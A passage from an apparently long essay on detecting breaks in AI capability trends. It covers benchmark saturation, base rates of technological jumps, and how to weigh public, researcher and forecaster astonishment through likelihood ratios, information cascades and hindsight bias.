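| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI, which is about a year's progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5's loss is lower than GPT-4o's by more than a year's progress at OpenAI's old rate, yet o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan compares the slopes of the two companies' curves, not their levels.

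Kaplan has a reason to stress the weaknesses of loss, since he was responding to a proposal to use it to limit Anthropic's models. His examples are still convincing, because many concern OpenAI's models and OpenAI's own loss figures. He adds that developers could change their loss figures by changing the training data or the test format, and that a limit on loss might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

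The two measures do sometimes move together. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2. The article also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. In the spring, Greenblatt had guessed about ten times that for Mythos. If Mythos is among these models, it may still have been unusually large for Anthropic, but computing power explains less of the jump than people assumed.

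| Series | Periods or groups compared | How much faster |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, time horizon and mathematics | Reasoning models against others | 2 to 3 times |
| WeirdML V2 | All models on one line | No change found |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 against the 19 months before | 1.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers | Same periods | 1.4 times |
| Time horizon | November 2026 estimate against the January one | 1.2 times |
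| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Since February 2026 against 2022 to 2025 | 7 times |

Averaging these ratios would be a mistake, because they compare different periods and their units aren't comparable. A sevenfold speedup in pretraining progress can add only moderately to capability if most recent gains came from the later stage of training. Performance on actual work may follow a different trend. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied.

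A forecaster should choose a series before looking for a break in it. If someone checks six independent series, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%. Real series are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but anyone who reports only the series with the most dramatic break still overstates the evidence.

### Objections to the trends themselves

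A sceptic may say that the trend was never as regular as it looked. Researchers can measure AI in many ways, and a chart whose points form a neat line is more likely to become famous than a messy one. Later points that leave the line may therefore reflect irregularity that this selection had hidden, rather than a break in the trend.

This is a good reason to distrust how closely the points fitted when a chart first came out, but it applies less to later points, because nobody could have selected a trend to fit results that did not exist yet. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and later models stayed on an exponential path, but a steeper one. So the sceptic is right that the original line was less dependable than it looked, but wrong that the regularity was an accident of selection. The objection applies more strongly to ECI's early years, because Epoch AI built the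 index after most of the models from those years had come out.

Another objection is that benchmarks can hide a break when they become too easy. The ARC-AGI benchmark from the earlier example has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 165 should score 98.4%, and one at 175 should score 99.8%. A ten-point gain in capability that would have raised an earlier model's score from 25% to 72% now adds less than two percentage points, which a few faulty questions could easily conceal.

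METR's data could show that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but could not set a firm upper limit on its ability. According to Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones available. When METR (2026) added more long tasks in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. Even then, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

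Saturation can also make a trend appear to change. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less, so it changed the slope of the trend line as well as its level. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the pace METR was then reporting.

Adding harder tests reduces the problem but makes old and new results harder to compare. The safest approach is to run the old models on the new tasks too, as METR did for 14 older models in January. If the slope changes only when the task set changes, the new tasks are the likely cause.

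### How often technologies jump

The evidence from any one series has to be combined with a base rate. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of machine-learning researchers, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years.

Ten events clearly passed that test, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. On average, large jumps made up 1.4% of new data points across all the trends, and 4.9% across the trends that had any. The average yearly rate of large jumps was about one in a thousand.

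AI Impacts was looking for jumps and chose many trends because someone suspected they contained one, so it treats the rates of jumps it found as an upper limit for an arbitrary trend. Historical records are also sparse, and long gaps between them can make a series of smaller steps look like a single large jump. The trends are not a random sample of technologies, since people keep careful records mostly of things they consider important.

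The size of the jumps is a bigger problem for applying these rates to AI. If Mythos was 5 points above a line that rises by 15.5 points a year, it was about four months ahead of the trend. A threshold of a century, about 300 times as long, would miss it. Smaller breaks like this are presumably much more common than large ones. The rates also don't cover slope changes, which matter more for long-range forecasts.

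The record of AI itself is short but concerns breaks of the right size. In Epoch AI's study, ECI starts in March 2022, about four and a half years before METR's November report, and it has one generally accepted break, in 2024. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a rate from so little data. It adds one imaginary year with a break and one without, which gives

$$\frac{1+1}{4.5+2}\approx 31\%$$

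a year. If about ten models a year set a new record, this is between 3% and 4% for each one. Counting Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 as a second break would raise the annual figure to 46% and the figure per record to about 6%. The 5% prior in the earlier example is within this range, but one or two events cannot support anything more precise.

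## How to update on other people's astonishment

How much a report of surprise counts as evidence depends on who makes it. A friend who cries at every film can't help you work out which films are sad. You can calculate a likelihood ratio for a report of astonishment, as you can for a score, by dividing how often that kind of person reports astonishment when a trend has broken by how often they report it when the trend is intact.

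### An example with illustrative figures

Suppose a much-discussed model comes out, and before hearing any reactions you put the chance of a trend break at 10%. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The last two give the probability of a break once you learn how one group reacted.

| Group | Astonished if the trend broke | Astonished if it did not | Likelihood ratio | If astonished | If not astonished |
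|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Researchers | 70% | 35% | 2 | 18% | 4.9% |
| Trend-tracking forecasters | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 4.7% |

In this example, the public's astonishment is the weakest evidence of a break, even though the public notices more breaks than anyone else. Out of 1,000 such releases, 100 come with a break. The public is astonished by 90 of those, but also by 630 of the other 900, so only one in eight of the releases that astonish it comes with a break. The forecasters are astonished by only 60 of the 100 releases with a break, but by just 90 of the others, so two in five of the releases that astonish them come with a break.

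Often the public is astonished by a release and the forecasters are not. If the groups react independently once we fix whether the trend broke, their ratios multiply. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.7}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx 0.063$$

which is a probability of about 6%. The excitement has lowered the chance of a break, because the forecasters' calm counts for more than the public's amazement. It has to be real calm, though. A forecaster who hasn't looked at the results yet, or is on holiday, has not failed to be astonished in the relevant sense.

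If all three groups are astonished, the same method gives 63%. That is probably too high, because researchers and forecasters read the same headlines as everyone else, and they read each other's posts.

### Which inputs matter most

The forecasters' false-alarm rate has the largest effect. If 5% of on-trend releases astonish them instead of 10%, their astonishment raises the probability of a break to 57%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probability rises to only 25%, and with a rate of 40%, to 14%. Noticing more breaks helps less. Even if they noticed every break, a false-alarm rate of 10% would limit the probability to 53%.

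The AI Digest survey gives some idea of how often forecasters are surprised when the trend holds. In 2025, when the Epoch index stayed on trend, about 14% of respondents' 80% ranges missed the result on three of the benchmarks, and 42% missed on revenue. If people are surprised whenever a result falls outside their range, a rate of 10% is a little low for benchmarks and far too low for revenue. At 42%, a forecaster's surprise is hardly stronger evidence of a break than the public's.

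There is much less evidence for the 60%. When METR reported Anthropic's faster progress in November 2026, Davidson and the *AI 2027* team were surprised and Mowshowitz was not, but that covers only one event and a few people who chose to write about it.

The evidence on the public's surprise comes from five famous episodes between 2022 and 2025. Four were on or near trend, and three of those caused astonishment or shock. The fifth was an acceleration, and it coincided with talk of a wall. Laplace's rule turns these counts into estimated rates of public astonishment of 67% without a break and 33% with one. The first is close to the table's 70%, but the second is far below its 90%. Because 33% is also lower than 67%, public astonishment would be evidence against a break, lowering its probability from 10% to about 5%. A single acceleration can't establish this, but it leaves both the direction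 and the size of the update in doubt. The 70% also applies only to releases that people talk about.

The researchers' figures are the least certain. AlphaGo's jump surprised specialists, but so did ChatGPT and the coding agents of December 2025, when the broad index was on trend. These cases suggest only that neither rate is near zero.

The prior matters as well. The record of breaks in AI suggested a probability of about 31% a year, or 3% to 4% for each record-setting model, so 10% is about right for three or four months. If you start from 4% for a single model, a forecaster's astonishment raises the probability to 20%, and the public's raises it to 5%. If you start from 31% for a whole year, the same reports raise it to 73% and 37%.

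### A thousand posts about one demonstration

A thousand astonished posts count as fewer than a thousand independent observations if most of the people posting watched the same clip, and as fewer still if they posted because others had. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as a situation in which people's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

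In their example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more than half the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Ann follows her hint and adopts, so Bob can tell that her hint favored adopting. If his does too, he adopts. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. If Bob also adopts, Carol will adopt even if her own hint is against it, because Ann's hint certainly favored adopting and Bob's probably did. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, so the next person is in the same position and adopts too, as does everyone after that.

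Here, "adopt" means "post that this model is a breakthrough". Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time and the initial probability of a breakthrough is 50%. After Ann and Bob have both posted, the probability is 75%. After a thousand more posts it is still 75%, so about one such wave in four is mistaken. A reader who treated just the first ten posts as independent hints would raise 7/3 to the tenth power and get odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favor of a breakthrough.

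Real feeds are less tidy than this. Some people have much better evidence than others and will contradict the crowd. Partial overlap is also more common than pure copying, and there is a simple formula for it. If $n$ reports are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, their average is as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand reports are worth about ten, and the next thousand add almost nothing.

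A little new information can also reverse a cascade, because the people in it are copying on thin evidence. That would fit the swing in opinion about AI between August and December 2025, although agents also did become more useful. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see each other's hints as well as their choices, information would keep accumulating and the crowd would eventually get it right. A post that includes the task, the prompt and the output is therefore much better evidence than one that only describes how its author felt.

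Readers may not fully allow for overlap without prompting. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants in Bonn, mostly students, to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Some participants saw all four. Others saw computer A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D, from which they could work out the originals. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The overlapping messages were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high estimate is in all of them. The median guess was 8 among people who saw the originals and 9.1 among people who saw the overlapping messages.

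Everyone had passed a quiz on how the computers produced the messages. Enke and Zimmermann scored the error from 0, for correcting the overlap completely, to 1, for ignoring it. The median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but hardly improved their answers. Having them work with both kinds of message drew their attention to the difference, and most then answered correctly. The error also nearly vanished with only two computers. A newspaper reader has no quiz and no diagram of who copied whom, so their error could well be larger, but the remedy is still to count the demonstrations rather than the posts.

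### Reporters look for astonished people

Suppose 1,000 researchers try a new model. If the model is on trend, 50 of them are astonished, and if the trend has broken, 500 are. A random survey of 100 would easily distinguish these cases. But a reporter could find three astonished researchers to quote in either case, so the article has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An article quoting ten would be nearly as uninformative.

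Social media feeds similarly select for surprise, because a researcher who found a model unremarkable has little to say about it, and few people will share what they do post. Even a large collection of reactions, such as the hundred or more that Proofs and Prompts gathered after OpenAI's October results, leaves out the mathematicians who were unimpressed and said nothing.

Readers could in principle correct for what they don't see. Enke (2017) tested this in a series of experiments in *What You See Is All There Is*. Some participants corrected fully, but many others stated exactly the beliefs they would have held if the missing information had never existed.

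### Memory of what one expected

A person who writes "I never saw this coming" is relying on memory, and knowing the outcome distorts memories of what one expected. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on the effect. In the first, Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, whether or not it was.

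In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People also interpreted the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. A remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed important to people who thought the British had won and much less important to people who thought the Gurkhas had.

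The other two experiments are closer to someone describing their own surprise. In one, students who knew an outcome had to answer as if they didn't, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who didn't know, and the gap was 8.7.

These experiments have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

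In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave the probability of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, without warning, the researchers asked them to recall those probabilities and then say which events they thought had happened. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was weaker for events they thought had not happened, with only 57% tending to remember giving lower probabilities than they had.

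This made the past seem less surprising than it had been. The students believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible did happen. Going by their memories, though, almost nothing to which they had given less than 30% ever occurred. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, an event with an original probability of 10% comes back as about 58% once a person thinks it has happened, which cuts its surprisal from 3.3 bits to 0.8. (Few such unlikely events happened, so the line is least reliable there.)

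Hindsight bias therefore leads people to report too little surprise. Suppose it halves the forecasters' rates of astonishment in the example, from 60% to 30% if the trend has broken and from 10% to 5% if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio of their astonishment is still 6, but their calm becomes weaker evidence against a break, lowering the probability from 10% to 7.6% instead of 4.7%.

Hindsight bias may not shrink both rates equally. *Surprise, defence, or making sense* (Pezzo, 2003) proposes that an unexpected outcome sends people looking for an explanation. If they find one, the outcome comes to seem foreseeable, and they show more hindsight bias than they would for an expected outcome. If they don't, they remain surprised, and the bias shrinks or even reverses. Results from Pezzo's four experiments support this model.

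Most people might soon forget being surprised by a real break if it has an obvious explanation, such as an unusually large training run, yet stay astonished for months by a puzzling result that fits the existing trend. *Making sense of surprise* explores a related idea, that how surprised people feel depends on how hard an outcome is to make sense of as well as on what they expected. If so, how astonished someone is can be a poor guide to their forecast error even when their memory is perfect.

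### Sounding amazed and sounding unmoved

A founder raising money, a campaigner seeking regulation and a blogger seeking readers all have reasons to describe a new model as a shock. Other people benefit from seeming unsurprised. Fischhoff remarks that it is flattering to believe, or to lead others to believe, that we would have known all along. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that intelligence analysts rarely appear, or "allow themselves to appear", very surprised by the events they follow.

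Feigned surprise weakens the evidence more than hidden surprise does. Suppose a fifth of the forecasters in the example always announce astonishment. The group's rates of reported astonishment rise to 68% with a break and 28% without one, so a report now raises the probability of a break to only 21%, about half the earlier figure. If a fifth instead never admit to being surprised, the rates fall to 48% and 8%, but their ratio is still 6, so a report of astonishment is as strong evidence of a break as before.

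Calm wording from a company needs care for a different reason. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up was less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that METR, working from the confidential version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public wording may have been sincere. Even so, readers could not have inferred from it that the speed-up was well below two.

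An admission is more credible when it harms the speaker. Cotra's admission in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities "again" was mildly embarrassing for a professional forecaster. Readers also admire candour, so the harm was limited, but anyone could check the dated forecast.

### Once you have the data

Suppose you have seen the score that a forecaster reacted to. Does the forecaster's astonishment tell you anything more about the trend? Write $B$ for a break, $D$ for the data and $R$ for the reaction. The evidence from both together is

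$$\frac{P(D,R\mid B)}{P(D,R\mid \text{not }B)}=\frac{P(D\mid B)}{P(D\mid \text{not }B)}\times\frac{P(R\mid D,B)}{P(R\mid D,\text{not }B)}$$

If the forecaster knows nothing about the trend beyond the data, the reaction depends only on the data. The last fraction is then 1, so the reaction adds no evidence. Philosophers and statisticians say that the data screen off the reaction. In the cascade example, Ann's choice is informative only because nobody else can see her hint.

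Ignoring this can produce large errors. In the one-observer example, the score alone raised the probability of a break from 5% to 22%. If the observer then read that the score had astonished a trend-tracking forecaster, and multiplied the odds by 6, the probability would rise to 63%. Nearly all of that increase would come from counting the same score twice.

Many people who had read only the public version of METR's November report reacted to it, including Cotra and Davidson. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, called its central finding significant the day after the report came out. Readers of the public report should not become more confident in an acceleration because these three writers took it seriously.

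Readers can still learn from their arguments. Cotra calculated how much extra research labour a doubling of progress requires, which a reader of the report may well not have worked out. But once readers have checked an argument, they no longer need to know how its author felt.

Other people's reactions are still useful to someone who hasn't seen the data, and for most people they are usually a sensible shortcut. The table of likelihood ratios is for readers who haven't seen the data.

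### When a reaction still adds something

Someone's surprise can be evidence even after you account for the data you have, if they were also reacting to information you lack. Laboratory staff and outside evaluators often have such information. According to Lorica, METR's team reviewed figures on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, though it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Most of the evidence the team found most informative is redacted, so an outsider can learn something from its conclusion that isn't in the published charts.

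How much you should update depends on how decisive the private evidence was. Suppose the public data leave you at 40% that progress has accelerated, and evaluators who see the private evidence endorse an acceleration 80% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. Their endorsement raises your probability to 64%. A modest likelihood ratio like this one (80 to 30) seems appropriate here, because METR writes that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very unsure what the redacted evidence showed overall.

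The impressions of AI lab staff deserve less weight than their access would suggest. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it judged that a survey of employees about their use of the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

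Private evidence usually becomes public later, which creates another chance to count it twice. If employees' alarm in March persuaded you that something unusual was coming, and in June the company releases the model that alarmed them, the release is new evidence only to the extent that it differs from what you had already inferred.

Another reason to listen to other people is that they may be better at reading ambiguous data. Anyone could look up METR's widely differing estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, but choosing between them requires judgement about how developers tune models to benchmarks and which scores are comparable. METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in March also took judgement to interpret, and Cotra wrote then that it was really hard to discriminate between capability levels in that range. An ideal reasoner would extract everything from $D$ in the equation above,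 but a reader who can't do this learns something from how a more skilled one interpreted the data.

A person's surprise is useful evidence only when their expertise bears on the question in doubt. A mathematician can judge far better than an outsider whether a proof contains a new idea, but that skill doesn't help them tell whether the slope of a capability index has changed.

Finally, some abilities have no benchmark yet, such as judging whether a research direction is worth a year of a student's time, or completing a vague project without a manager's supervision. For these, the expert's judgement is the measurement, so there are no other data that would make it redundant. But detecting a break requires earlier judgements to compare with. A programmer who has given every new model the same awkward project for two years has a short series of results, and a sudden change in them could indicate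 a break. Someone trying a model on such a project for the first time has only one data point, which shows what the model can do but not how fast models are improving.

### Questions to put to any report

How much someone's surprise should count as evidence depends mostly on what they forecast, when they forecast it, which series they were following, and how often they have been surprised before.

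Cotra's March report gives unusually full answers. It restates a forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, with percentiles, from only seven weeks earlier. The word "again" in the title shows that there had been earlier misses.

One reader's response to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives almost no evidence that the trend has broken. The reader had an idea outside their own expertise, and Claude Opus researched, designed, tested and improved it, then helped to patent it. The experience left them "more and more convinced" that progress was accelerating even faster than people imagined. The story may be accurate, and it is an impressive example of what the model could do. But the reader hadn't recorded which version the project started with, so the story can't be used to compare one model with the next.

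The date of the forecast matters because surprise relative to an old one, like the 2022 forecasts of Olympiad gold, doesn't show that anything changed this month. It also matters which series the surprise is about. Astonishment at OpenAI's loss curve, for example, is evidence about pretraining, and applying it to the time horizon requires a separate argument.

If you have a record of someone's past reactions, you can use their own false-alarm rate instead of the group's. Suppose a forecaster has commented on ten on-trend releases and was astonished by none of them. Laplace's rule puts their false-alarm rate at about 8%. If they are astonished by 60% of real breaks, their astonishment now would raise a 10% prior that the trend has broken to 44%. If they had been astonished by three of the ten releases, the prior would rise only to 17%, slightly less than in the earlier example of an ordinary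 researcher.
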